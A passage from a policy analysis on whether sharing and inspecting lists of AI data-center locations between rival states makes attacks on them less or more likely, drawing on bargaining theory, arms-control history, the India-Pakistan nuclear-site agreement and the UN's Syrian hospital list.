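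Kim's worry about trust applies to AI even when nobody is planning an attack. Outsiders' estimates of China's AI computing power are uncertain by millions of H100-equivalents. If China honestly declared 2 million, an American agency that believed the figure was 4 million would suspect China of hiding half, and might search for data centers that did not exist.

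## When openness prevents an attack and when it invites one

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor despite a clean inspection report, while Washington and Moscow held lists of each other's missile silos for about thirty years without attacking them. Political scientists have proposed several reasons why governments attack one another, and openness helps much more against some of these causes than others.

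### Why governments fight when a deal would cost less

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Fighting is worth 48 to the stronger state and 32 to the weaker. Both do better with any split that gives the stronger state between 48 and 68. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments fight anyway and found two main reasons.

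Fearon's first explanation for war is private information. A government knows more than its rival about its own strength and resolve, and it has reasons to bluff, so the two may disagree about what settlement the balance of power justifies. His second is a commitment problem, in which a government cannot make believable promises about how it will use its future power. Fearon also considered disputes over things that cannot be divided, though he doubted that they mattered much. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that these are commitment problems too, because two states could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds as a war and none of the damage, if each trusted the other to accept the result.

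Openness directly reduces private information. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could go to war with each expecting to win. Declarations checked by inspectors would narrow their disagreement about who would win. But *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers commitment problems the greater danger in the period before one state builds superintelligence. Openness does less to solve those, because a government can show a rival every chip it owns and still not prove what it will do once it is far stronger.

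### A rival that will soon be much stronger

Powell shows that a fast shift in power can cause a war even between governments that know everything about each other. A state that expects to grow stronger would like to prevent war by promising its rival a generous share of whatever they dispute. But once it is stronger, it has no reason to keep that promise. The rival expects this and attacks while it still has a good chance of winning.

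When both governments care about the long run, Powell's condition for war is

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the growing state's chance of winning a war and d is the share of the disputed value that war would destroy. If war destroys 20%, a shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to an attack. If it destroys only 5%, a shift of just over 5 points is enough. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough, because a chance cannot rise by more than 100 points.

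The losses from a war therefore matter as much as the speed of the shift. Between nuclear powers they could be enormous, which is one reason Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over seemingly harmless activity in a data center. They add that leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. However, a government might expect only small losses from striking a few buildings if it thought the fighting would stop there. Powell's formula fits such a strike only loosely, because it assumes that war eliminates one of the states.

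Information can also bring a war closer. Powell's example is Britain, which made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure what he wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, the British government became increasingly confident that it could not satisfy him, and it went to war. A declaration showing that a state was about to complete a superintelligence project could have the same effect on a rival that had hoped the project was less advanced.

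Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state does not simply limit its own future power, as states sometimes do by creating demilitarized zones or giving up weapons programs. A treaty limit on AI training would be a similar measure, and declarations would help other governments see that the limit was holding. Without a limit, the same declarations would only let them watch power shift.

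A state could instead keep its AI program and promise not to abuse the result. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might make such a promise believable and identify two difficulties. Breaking a promise normally damages a government's reputation, but a government about to dominate the world may not care. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take over or because the current ones want more as more becomes possible. Patell and Guest still think restraint deserves consideration, since rivals may also doubt that AI could give any state such dominance.

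### Fear of being attacked first

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied a danger that can arise even if neither side wants anything from the other. His example is a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Each would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling asked whether rational calculation could multiply such fears.

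A hypothetical case shows how uncertainty about a rival might lead to an attack. A government faces a rival that could be any of ten kinds, all equally likely, and the rival faces the same uncertainty. The first kind would attack regardless. The second would attack if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 5%, the third if it thought the chance was above 15%, and so on up to 85% for the tenth. The first kind alone makes the chance 10%, so the second kind attacks too. This raises the chance to 20%, which is enough for the third, and the process continues until all ten kinds attack, although only the first would have attacked without fear of being attacked.

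Powell connects this with preventive war. A government that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power toward the rival. The threshold in his model is the same as before. If war destroys 20% of the value, fighting breaks out when striking first instead of second improves a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

Data centers do not fit this pattern well now because they hold no missiles, but that would change if AI systems in them ran the rival's cyberattacks or guided its air defenses. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, wanted arms control to leave each side's forces "less in need of striking quickly". As armed forces come to depend on large data centers, a shared list of locations could work against that aim.

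### Attacks by mistake

The shifts in power that Powell describes can come from outside causes such as economic growth, but Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts follow from a state's own decision to invest in its military. If rivals can see that decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and nobody fights. If they cannot, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present them with the result. Rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence, and may even attack a state that was not arming.

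The political scientist David Lake, who disagreed with Debs and Monteiro about the Iraq War, summarized their model on the blog Duck of Minerva. In it, preventive war becomes more likely as the attacker stands to lose less, as the attack becomes more effective, and as the attacker becomes less certain about the other state's program. Inspections could reduce that uncertainty, but a list of addresses alone could make an attack more effective without doing so. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that openness could reduce uncertainty by assuring adversaries that no secret clusters or training runs exist.

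Rivals can't expect to see everything that matters about each other's AI development. An inspector can count the chips in a data center, but a decision to let AI systems take over AI research might change only the software. Openness could therefore make a mistaken attack less likely without bringing the lasting peace that Debs and Monteiro's model predicts when visibility is perfect.

### How much openness a deal needs

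*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) introduced the transparency-security tradeoff. It starts from a puzzle like Fearon's. Arms races are costly, with about $2.7 trillion in military spending in 2016 alone, so rivals should usually prefer a deal that preserves the balance of power for less money.

In the model, one state could build a forbidden weapon and a rival wants to prevent it. In each period, the rival can offer concessions, attack, or start an arms race. The state chooses whether to let inspectors in and whether to work on the weapon secretly. Secret work costs money and may take several periods. In a deal, the rival makes concessions as long as it does not catch the state cheating.

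The deal has to meet two requirements. The state must expect the rival to catch it often enough that cheating is not worthwhile, and more openness makes this easier. But inspections must not reveal so much militarily useful information that the rival does better by attacking than by keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman treat the second requirement as a commitment problem, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to use what it has learned.

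Suppose the state would cheat unless inspectors had at least a 70% chance of catching it, but the access needed for even a 50% chance would tempt the rival to attack. Then no deal is possible. If a better inspection method let the chance of detection reach 80% before the rival was tempted, any arrangement that gave inspectors a chance between 70% and 80% would work.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections gave the rival no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, however decisive the weapon and however quickly the state could build it. With good enough monitoring, the rival would notice cheating at once, so it would be no worse off than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of the race. In principle this applies even to superintelligence, but inspectors would have to be able to recognize the forbidden work, and Coe and Vaynman assume that false alarms are rare.

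### Battleships, aircraft and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on arms negotiations between the world wars. The naval treaties signed in Washington and London limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, where spies and newspapers could follow the work. The same powers failed to limit their air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so a limit would have required inspectors inside them. Britain refused because inspections would have revealed how poorly prepared its defenses were. Its admirals thought inspectors would discover how small its stocks had become, and ministers feared that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise of protection.

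A frontier data center is large, slow to build and visible from outside, like a battleship. But the same machines can serve civilian customers or a forbidden project, as in an aircraft factory. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, rivals could verify a limit on the number of very large sites with little more than satellites, but they would need inspectors to verify a limit on what those sites compute.

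The Cold War cases suggest that the tradeoff can change. Negotiations to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, after satellites made it possible to count silos without inspectors. Mobile intermediate-range missiles still required inspections. The United States first demanded access "anytime anywhere", then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final arrangement gave inspectors access to one production plant and used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones.

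Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This happened after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, so the new leadership may explain the treaty just as well as the new inspection plan does. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives political change a larger role, arguing that uncertainty after a leadership transition or social unrest can make arms control possible.

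Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq is more open to dispute. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the agency that hid the weapons and guarded him. In captured recordings, officials worry that inspections would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the tradeoff between openness and security there would have been no war in 2003. But by their own account Saddam planned to restart the programs once sanctions ended, and the United States was already trying to overthrow him, so even complete openness might not have satisfied American officials.

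The three arms races in the study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the tradeoff is common, though not necessarily decisive each time. Stalin, for example, would probably have built his bomb whatever inspectors were allowed to see.

The tradeoff also explains a gap in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Inspectors had thorough access to reactors and enrichment plants but none to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman think access to the bases might have given the United States valuable targeting information for a later war. They cite Austin Long's article "If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal".

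### Why AI is a hard case

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the tradeoff is worst for technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike and are closely mixed. Inspectors need to see more if they cannot easily tell a forbidden use from a permitted one, and they are more likely to come across other secrets if the technology is spread through the economy and the armed forces. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) applies this argument to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

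They are more hopeful about an agreement limited to superintelligence development, which could succeed even if the tradeoff were far from ideal. They also argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. A government that believed this would have less reason to cheat, so less intrusive monitoring might be enough to hold it to a deal.

War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, published a more pessimistic view. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and that neither could escape the other's retaliation. If winning the AI race could bring a lasting monopoly, the two sides might have no such reason for restraint. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the reward for cheating would be so large that inspectors would have to be almost certain of catching it.

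### Working through an invented case

A simple rule brings these arguments together. Suppose a rival attacks a data center if

q × s × L > C

where q is how likely the rival thinks it is that the project is intolerable, s is the chance that an attack would work, L is the loss the rival would avoid by stopping an intolerable project, and C is the cost of attacking. All the numbers that follow are invented. L is 100 and C is 15.

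| What the owner does | q | s | Expected gain from attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declares nothing | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12 | No attack |
| Hands over a list without inspections | 0.3 | 0.6 | 18 | Attack |
| Hands over a list and passes inspections | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | No attack |

The list raises the chance of a successful attack by half. Without inspections, it doesn't reduce the rival's suspicion, because an owner with a secret project could hand over the same list. Successful inspections cut the suspicion to a third, which more than offsets the better targeting. In general, openness makes an attack less tempting if suspicion falls by a larger factor than the chance of success rises.

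The rival holds back in this case as long as suspicion, q, stays below 0.25, so q does not have to fall as far as 0.1. An attack becomes less tempting than it was at the start only if q falls below 0.2. If inspections brought q down to 0.22, the gain from attacking would be 13.2. The rival would not attack, but it would be closer to attacking than if the owner had declared nothing.

Different sites and rivals give different results.

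| Case | Cost of attacking | Gain with no declaration | Gain with a list only | Gain with a list and successful inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival already knows the location (s rises from 0.58 to 0.6) | 15 | 17.4 | 18 | 6 |
| Small site the rival had not found (s rises from 0.1 to 0.6) | 15 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| Open race to superintelligence (q stays at 0.95) | 50 | 38 | 57 | 57 |

The largest data centers resemble the top row. The rival can already hit them, so a list barely helps it, and only inspections can remove its reason to attack. Refusing to declare such a site does not protect it, since the rival already stands to gain more from an attack than it would lose.

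For a small hidden site, secrecy is the best protection. Declaring the site doubles a rival's gain from attacking it, from 3 to 6, even if inspections succeed. That is still well below the attack's cost of 15, but if the owner had little ability to hit back, the cost might be only 5. A complete, honest and verified declaration would then lead to an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

### When the fear is correct

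In an open race, the rival is nearly sure, correctly, that the project is intolerable, and inspections can only confirm this. If the rival would lose 15 by attacking, it would attack with or without the list. If it would lose 50, perhaps because the owner has nuclear weapons, it would attack only with the list, which raises the gain from 38 to 57.

Even in less extreme cases, inspections sometimes raise suspicion. Patell and Guest write that a rival may be unsure whether AI could give one state overwhelming power, whether the other state is on course to get it, and whether that state would use the power to crush others. If the rival assigns these probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, each conditional on the ones before, their product is about 0.3, the level of suspicion in the first table. An inspected declaration mainly affects the second probability, and a believable promise of restraint mainly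 affects the third.

If the middle figure fell from 0.6 to 0.2, overall suspicion would be about 0.1, as in the table's bottom row. Inspectors would achieve this if they caught five out of every six owners who were on course and never accused anyone else. But half of all inspections would then find a dangerous project, and in those cases the middle figure would become 1, overall suspicion would rise to about 0.49, and the gain from attacking would be about 29.

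A fair-minded rival's average suspicion must be the same before and after inspections unless owners change what they do, so openness cannot calm the rival in every case. A limit on which projects are allowed can change what owners do, because an owner who knows that inspectors will probably catch a forbidden project may never start one. Inspections then bring bad news less often. Without a limit, inspections only separate the dangerous projects from the harmless ones, and may show the rival which to attack.

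How a country reacts to monitoring results also depends on whether it is ahead or behind in the AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the pressure to deploy advanced AI before a competitor does. If reliable monitoring shows that the competitor will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can slow down and work on safety. The competitor might find the same exchange of information alarming, because it would learn how far behind it was. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders would be especially likely to risk a preventive war if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Much of today's restraint may depend on leaders not believing that a rival's AI is improving this way, and if it were, good inspections would end that disbelief.

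### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats retaliation as part of a fixed cost, but nobody can estimate that cost well, because governments cannot tell a 3.5% chance of nuclear war from a 5% one. That difference can decide whether the rival attacks. Suppose a nuclear war would cost the rival 1,000, ten times the loss it wants to prevent. A 3.5% chance of war would add 35 to the basic cost of 15, giving the 50 used for the open race, in which the list leads to an attack. A 5% chance would raise the total to 65, and the rival would not attack whatever the list revealed, because even complete certainty about the project would bring a gain of only 60.

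The rival in the example either attacks or does nothing, whereas the governments in Fearon's model can bargain. A rival that had learned where to strike could threaten to attack unless it got inspections, a slower program or something unrelated to AI. The owner might give in, so a list could harm the owner without any attack. Bargaining could also prevent attacks that the rule predicts, if the rival would accept a limit on the project instead.

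Compute does not reveal all progress in AI. If two thirds of the rival's suspicion came from fear of better algorithms, chip inspections could at most reduce q from 0.3 to 0.2. The rival would then be as tempted as before the declaration, with a gain of 12. It might also mistake a clean report on chips for proof that nothing dangerous was happening.

A register would have many readers, each with its own suspicions and its own risks in attacking. Inspections could reassure nine governments but not a tenth, which could still attack. Some readers, such as a government already at war with the owner, would not care whether the AI project was dangerous, so inspections could not make an attack less tempting to them.

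## Lists exchanged to protect sites from attack

Governments also share locations so that the receiver knows what not to attack. Soldiers and aid workers call these no-strike lists. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every year since 1992, and neither is known to have attacked a listed site. In Syria, the United Nations gave Russia the coordinates of hospitals and clinics, but aircraft still bombed several of them.

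### India and Pakistan

Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981 made Pakistan fear that India would do the same to its uranium enrichment plants near Islamabad. According to Mehmood's *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (2024), Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in 1983 that Pakistan would answer a strike by hitting nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In December 1985 the two countries' leaders, Rajiv Gandhi and Zia-ul-Haq, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Their governments signed a formal agreement on December 31, 1988, and it took effect in January 1991.

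The agreement between India and Pakistan, which Akhtar and Neog (2024) reprint in *Through the Sands of Time*, has three short articles. Each country must refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations, including reactors, fuel factories, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of significant amounts of radioactive material. Every January 1, each country tells the other the latitude and longitude of its sites. Nobody inspects the sites to check the lists. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts, but India suspected that this would lead to mutual inspections, and Pakistan gave way.

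The governments keep the lists secret, and only those of 1999 have become public. They give degrees and minutes but no seconds, like most of the locations exchanged under START I. Mehmood estimates that this rounding and other deliberate vagueness locate a site only to within a radius of three to six kilometers, an area of up to about 113 square kilometers. For some sensitive sites, the two countries give only the position of a nearby town. He concludes that the lists are useless for targeting, which is convincing for a bunker or a laboratory. Like START I's rounding, this vagueness would not hide a frontier data center, though it might hide a much smaller site.

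Mehmood also argues that either government may leave a site off its list without breaking the agreement. The text is stricter, since it refers to each country's installations without exceptions. Each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, but Mehmood found no official accusation of a violation. It is unclear whether the agreement protects a site that its owner has left off its list.

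The agreement came under strain in 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on April 22, India suspended a treaty on sharing river water. ThePrint reported that Pakistan claimed in response the right to suspend "all bilateral agreements with India", which would have included this one. During four days of fighting in May, India struck several Pakistani air bases. One was near the Kirana Hills, where analysts have long suspected that Pakistan stores nuclear weapons. India's air force denied hitting the hills, and the IAEA reported no release of radiation from any Pakistani nuclear facility. On January 1, 2026, the two governments exchanged lists for the 35th year in a row (News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement*, 2026), although relations had been frozen since the fighting.

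### Agreement or deterrence

Toby Dalton, an American specialist in nuclear policy, thinks the agreement is now mostly symbolic. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and in his view fear of retaliation keeps them from attacking each other's nuclear sites. There is some historical support for this view. Neither country attacked in the tense years before 1988, when threats were the only protection. The agreement also did not reassure Pakistan in May 1998. On the morning of its first nuclear test, Pakistan summoned India's envoy over reports of a coming Indian and Israeli strike. India and Israel both denied planning one.

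Mehmood credits the agreement with more modest effects. Military planners presumably mark the listed coordinates as places that missiles and aircraft must not hit. A commander who wanted to strike one would need permission from political leaders, which takes time. Both countries also seem to have relaxed the costly air defenses they had built around their nuclear sites. Much of this is inference, because military plans are secret. These effects are compatible with deterrence, because deterrence discourages leaders from ordering an attack while a list helps prevent attacks they did not intend.

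India and Pakistan had agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and India proposed in 1994 and 1998 to extend the agreement to cities and economic centers. Pakistan refused both times. Its conventional forces are much weaker than India's, and it relies on the threat to Indian cities to deter an invasion. In 1994 it asked India to pull back troops, long-range aircraft and missiles in exchange, but India was not interested. The two countries could agree on nuclear sites because neither had built its defense on threatening them.

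### The hospitals in Syria

In September 2014, the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, began giving the locations of aid sites in Syria to the American-led coalition, and later also to Russia and Turkey. Hospitals and relief groups volunteered their coordinates, which OCHA passed on without checking. It did not send them to the rebels or to the Syrian government, which it expected Russia to inform. By late 2018 the list held 778 sites, according to The Century Foundation, an American think tank. Twelve aid organizations with 60 clinics in rebel territory had joined that April. They said they did not trust Russia or Syria to respect the law, but they hoped the list would deter attacks and make them easier to report.

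Syrian and Russian forces began an offensive in northwest Syria in April 2019. A New York Times investigation, reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat as *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*, compiled a list of 182 sites that relief groups had registered for protection. It found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them, all hospitals or clinics, by the end of the year. The newspaper had earlier traced attacks on four listed hospitals on May 5 and 6 to Russian aircraft by matching observers' logs of Russian flights with recordings of pilots confirming their bombing (The Moscow Times, 2019).

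The UN secretary-general appointed a board of inquiry, which examined six incidents and reported in April 2020. *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, a teaching case by Hamza published by the Red Cross, reproduces much of the board's summary. The table shows four of the incidents.

| Site and date of attack in 2019 | Who had received the coordinates | Who the board thought responsible |
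|---|---|---|
| Rakaya health center, May 3 | Russia | Syrian government, "highly probable" |
| Kafr Nabutha health center, May 7 | Russia | Syrian government and its allies, "plausible" |
| Nayrab refugee camp, May 14 | The coalition and Turkey | Rebels or the jihadist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, "probable" |
| Ariha child protection center, July 28 | Russia | Syrian government and/or its allies, "highly probable" |

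The board did not name Russia as responsible for any attack. Syria ignored its requests to visit, so the board relied on witnesses, satellite pictures and information from aid groups, and it made no legal findings (UN News, 2020). It confirmed that the coordinates sent to Russia for the three medical and child protection centers were accurate. But it could not establish whether Russia had passed them to the Syrian government, so it is unclear whether the pilots or their commanders ever saw them. The groups suspected of shelling the refugee camp were not on OCHA's mailing list.

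Mark Lowcock, who ran OCHA, asked the Security Council in May 2019 why a hospital would share its location "if that information is simply being used to target the hospital". The head of health services in the rebel province of Idlib said the bombing had become more precise after clinics joined the list. But Physicians for Human Rights had counted 566 attacks on medical facilities since 2011, many of them before the list existed. One hospital was bombed in May 2019 although its registered coordinates pointed to an unrelated building 765 meters away, so the attackers must have found it by other means. Some aid workers had always assumed that Russia and Syria could find the hospitals without help. The list may have made some attacks easier, but there is much stronger evidence that attackers wanted to hit hospitals than that they needed the list to do it.

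Such lists work better when attackers want to avoid the sites. In Yemen, OCHA's list reached about 64,000 sites, and Lowcock said it had largely protected aid operations from accidental harm by the Saudi-led coalition. In Syria, the list still made it harder for Russia to plead ignorance, and Russia responded by trying to discredit the list. Its ambassador claimed that one registered hospital stored firearms and that the UN had supplied 12 false coordinates in a single month. Some of his claims were false, but one relief group had registered the wrong location for 14 of its 19 sites.

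The hospitals also had no way to threaten an attacker. India and Pakistan can each destroy what the other has listed, so each has something to lose by breaking the agreement. The United States and China would be in a similar position if they exchanged lists of data centers. A smaller country that hosted large data centers would be more like the hospitals, unless an ally was willing to retaliate for it.

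### What the law protects

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, gives special protection to dams, dikes and nuclear power stations. Armed forces may not attack them, even when they are military targets, if the attack could release dangerous forces such as radiation and cause severe civilian losses. A power station loses this protection if its electricity regularly and directly supports military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The article does not cover enrichment plants or research reactors. India, Pakistan, Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol.

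The IAEA's general conference declared in 1985 and 1990 that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the principles of the UN Charter. Its resolutions do not bind governments. In 1987 it called an international agreement on the subject urgent, as Akhtar and Neog recount, but no worldwide agreement followed. The Security Council's Resolution 487 condemned the attack on Osirak without creating a general ban. The Treaty of Pelindaba, an African treaty, forbids its members to attack nuclear installations in Africa.

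A burning data center releases no radiation, so it falls under the ordinary rules. Armed forces may attack an object only if it is a military objective, meaning that it makes an effective contribution to military action and that destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A building that stores intelligence or runs targeting software for an army would normally meet this test. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that the advantage does not depend on whether the owner keeps copies elsewhere.

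The law is hardest to apply when one building does both civilian and military work. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* sets out the prevailing view that a military use makes the entire building a lawful target. The United States and Israel do not count the civilian servers inside when they judge whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks an attacker must count them and, where feasible, choose a method that spares them. Both sides would count harm to patients after a hospital's systems failed, but not inconvenience such as customers losing access to their bank accounts for a day.

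Lawyers cannot easily apply these rules to the attacks in the Gulf. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) regards the Iranian strikes as probable war crimes. Just Security finds too little public information to decide, because nobody outside Amazon and its customers knows whether any army was using those buildings. An attacker in doubt must presume that a building is civilian. A declaration of use verified by inspectors would remove some of this doubt, but it would also show an attacker which buildings it could lawfully hit.

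An attacker may want to strike a training site because it fears what the finished model will do. Having trained a military model in the past does not make a building a lawful target, though future military use can if the attacker is almost certain of it. Even before these rules apply, the UN Charter forbids a peacetime attack except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. Most preventive attacks on a data center would therefore be illegal, but Israel carried out its raid on the Osirak reactor even though that was illegal too.

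### What a pledge would need

Researchers have begun to propose protections for data centers, such as the formal promise Mazarr wants from the United States and China. *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) calls for an international legal framework covering data centers and undersea cables. UNIDIR suggests using a new UN forum on digital security to discuss voluntary norms for infrastructure that serves both civilians and armies. These proposals are still far from a text that two rival governments could sign.

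A pledge would first need to define which sites it covers. India and Pakistan could agree on what a reactor is, but a data center can be used for anything from storing bank records to training a frontier AI model. The simplest rule would protect only the sites on the exchanged list. Owners would then have a reason to declare everything, since a site they left out would be unprotected. The governments would also have to decide what counts as an attack. States disagree on whether a cyber operation that causes no physical damage is an "attack" under the law of war (UNIDIR, 2026), so a pledge that did not define the word would leave that question open.

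Military work would have to move out of the protected buildings, because no government would promise to spare a site that was directing missiles at it. Such a promise would also give the other side a reason to move its military computing there. Just Security mentions South Korea's dedicated defense data center and the self-contained units that Amazon builds for the Pentagon as ways to separate military from civilian computing. Separation is harder for frontier AI, because the same companies serve military and civilian customers. American forces reportedly kept using Anthropic's Claude in the war against Iran, probably on Amazon's servers. A pledge might have to let companies train general-purpose models at protected sites but require armed forces to run their copies elsewhere.

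Somebody would have to check that listed data centers were kept separate from military use. The Syrian government claimed that armed groups had taken over every health facility in Idlib and were using them as military posts and weapons stores. A UN board of inquiry found no evidence of this at the Rakaya health center, but only after the center had been bombed. OCHA, the UN humanitarian office, had never required the governments receiving its list to accept that the sites were humanitarian. If inspectors from both sides visited a data center before it was listed, and regularly afterward, an attacker would find it harder to justify a strike by claiming the site was military.

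The hardest requirement to meet is giving governments a reason to keep the promise in a crisis. In the invented example used earlier, a rival that held a list without inspections stood to gain 18 and lose 15 by attacking. If breaking a pledge added 5 to the loss, through lost trust and retaliation against its own data centers, the rival would hold back. In the open race to superintelligence, it stood to gain 57 and lose 50, so the same pledge would raise the loss only to 55, not quite enough to deter an attack. A pledge therefore works best against attacks that are only barely worthwhile, and worst when a government believes that its independence is at stake.

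### Giving up the threat of sabotage

A general pledge not to attack, if governments believed it, would remove the threat MAIM depends on, and a government could then race to develop AI without fear of sabotage. The trailing side would give up more than the leader, since sabotage might be its only way to keep the leader from getting further ahead. China would be in a similar position to Pakistan when India proposed protecting cities. It would have good reason to refuse unless the United States also accepted a limit on training, so that China no longer needed the threat.

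A pledge could instead cover only physical attacks. Since Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that strikes on data centers would be needed, a ban on bombing would restrict their strategy fairly little. Mehmood recommends the opposite for India and Pakistan, whose agreement he wants to extend explicitly to cyberattacks. The compromise would last only while cyber sabotage worked. If companies learned to keep foreign hackers out, as Mowshowitz expects, the rival would have to choose between breaking the pledge and letting the project finish.

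States could also pledge not to attack a site unless its owner breaks the rules. The draft treaty to ban superintelligence works roughly this way, allowing force only as a last resort. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I is also conditional, because a nuclear power station can lose its protection. The danger is that the attacker decides for itself whether the protection has lapsed, as Syria did when it declared that hospitals were no longer hospitals.

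The Geneva Conventions require an attacker to give a warning before striking a hospital that fighters are misusing and, in all appropriate cases, to allow a reasonable time for the misuse to stop. A pledge for data centers could require the same, with inspectors admitted during the waiting period. Supporters of MAIM would object that a warning gives the owner time to copy its model to another site or finish training it. The waiting period would therefore have to be short, perhaps days, and the owner would have to halt the disputed training run until the inspectors reported.

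## What to declare, how precisely, to whom and when

A pledge not to attack listed sites might not hold in a crisis, so a government would also want to limit what its list reveals. It can leave facts out, state them less precisely, share them with fewer people or share them later. These limits would also give inspectors less information, and how much that matters depends on what the treaty forbids.

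### Which facts to include

The least a state can declare is a national total. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* outlines steps toward its full treaty in which the United States and China would confidentially exchange data-center locations and capacities once a year, while other countries would at first volunteer only the number of their large data centers and AI models. An attacker can't locate data centers from a total, but neither can inspectors, and outside estimates are too rough to check whether the total is accurate.

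Inspectors need addresses to visit sites, and a full list also helps expose undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared chips follow the rules and checking that nobody has a hidden data center. If a government knew only which districts the declared sites were in and noticed a suspicious building, it would have to ask the inspection agency whether the owner had declared it. The treaty could limit the number of these questions so that no government could ask about every building in a district.

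Exact chip counts matter more to inspectors than to attackers. If a campus has 180,000 chips and the state declares only that it has more than 100,000, the owner could move 79,000 of them to a secret site without making the declaration false. An attacker doesn't need an exact count to hit the building, though it might use one to choose between targets. A treaty could require two files, one with addresses and rough sizes and the other with chip serial numbers, listed by site but with a code in place of each site's name. Inspectors would learn the code only for the site they were visiting, and the agency could still notice if the same chip appeared at two sites.

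The draft treaty's register would also include how the chips are connected. Chips that train a model together exchange much more data than chips that answer customers' questions, so a group of chips with slow outside connections cannot efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could enforce a limit on the speed of those connections with physical access, without seeing the owner's code. A state could then keep a building's work secret and still show that the building could not train a large model. But each building it cleared this way would leave fewer places where the training could be happening.

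A state could delay reporting a site's current use by a few months. That may be soon enough under a treaty that only requires safety tests before a model's wide release, but under a ban on large training runs, the owner could finish a forbidden model and copy it elsewhere before anybody knew. Harack and colleagues describe a similar bargain over checking how states use finished models. The owner wants a delay for security and the other side wants quick answers, but without a delay there might be no agreement. The two sides could start with a long delay and shorten it as trust grew.

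The register can omit details of each site's power supply. Baker and colleagues propose measuring electricity use inside data centers to check that the declared work accounts for it, and inspectors can read a meter without a map of the cables leading to the site. Inspectors need floor plans to be sure they have seen every room, but they can study those at the site.

### How precise a location should be

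Rounding protects a site only if the rounded area contains other buildings that look like it. START's rounding to the nearest minute left an area of about 2.3 square kilometers at 48 degrees north, and rounding to the nearest tenth of a degree would leave about 83. Suppose a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents is in a suburb with four similar-looking buildings per square kilometer, such as hospitals and supermarkets. The number of candidates is then roughly

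2.3 × 4 ≈ 9 with rounding to a minute, and 83 × 4 ≈ 330 with rounding to a tenth of a degree.

Rounding a small data center's declared position can help protect it, because an attacker with no other information could hardly bomb 330 buildings to hit one. A frontier campus can't be confused with other buildings in this way, so rounding its position would only inconvenience inspectors.

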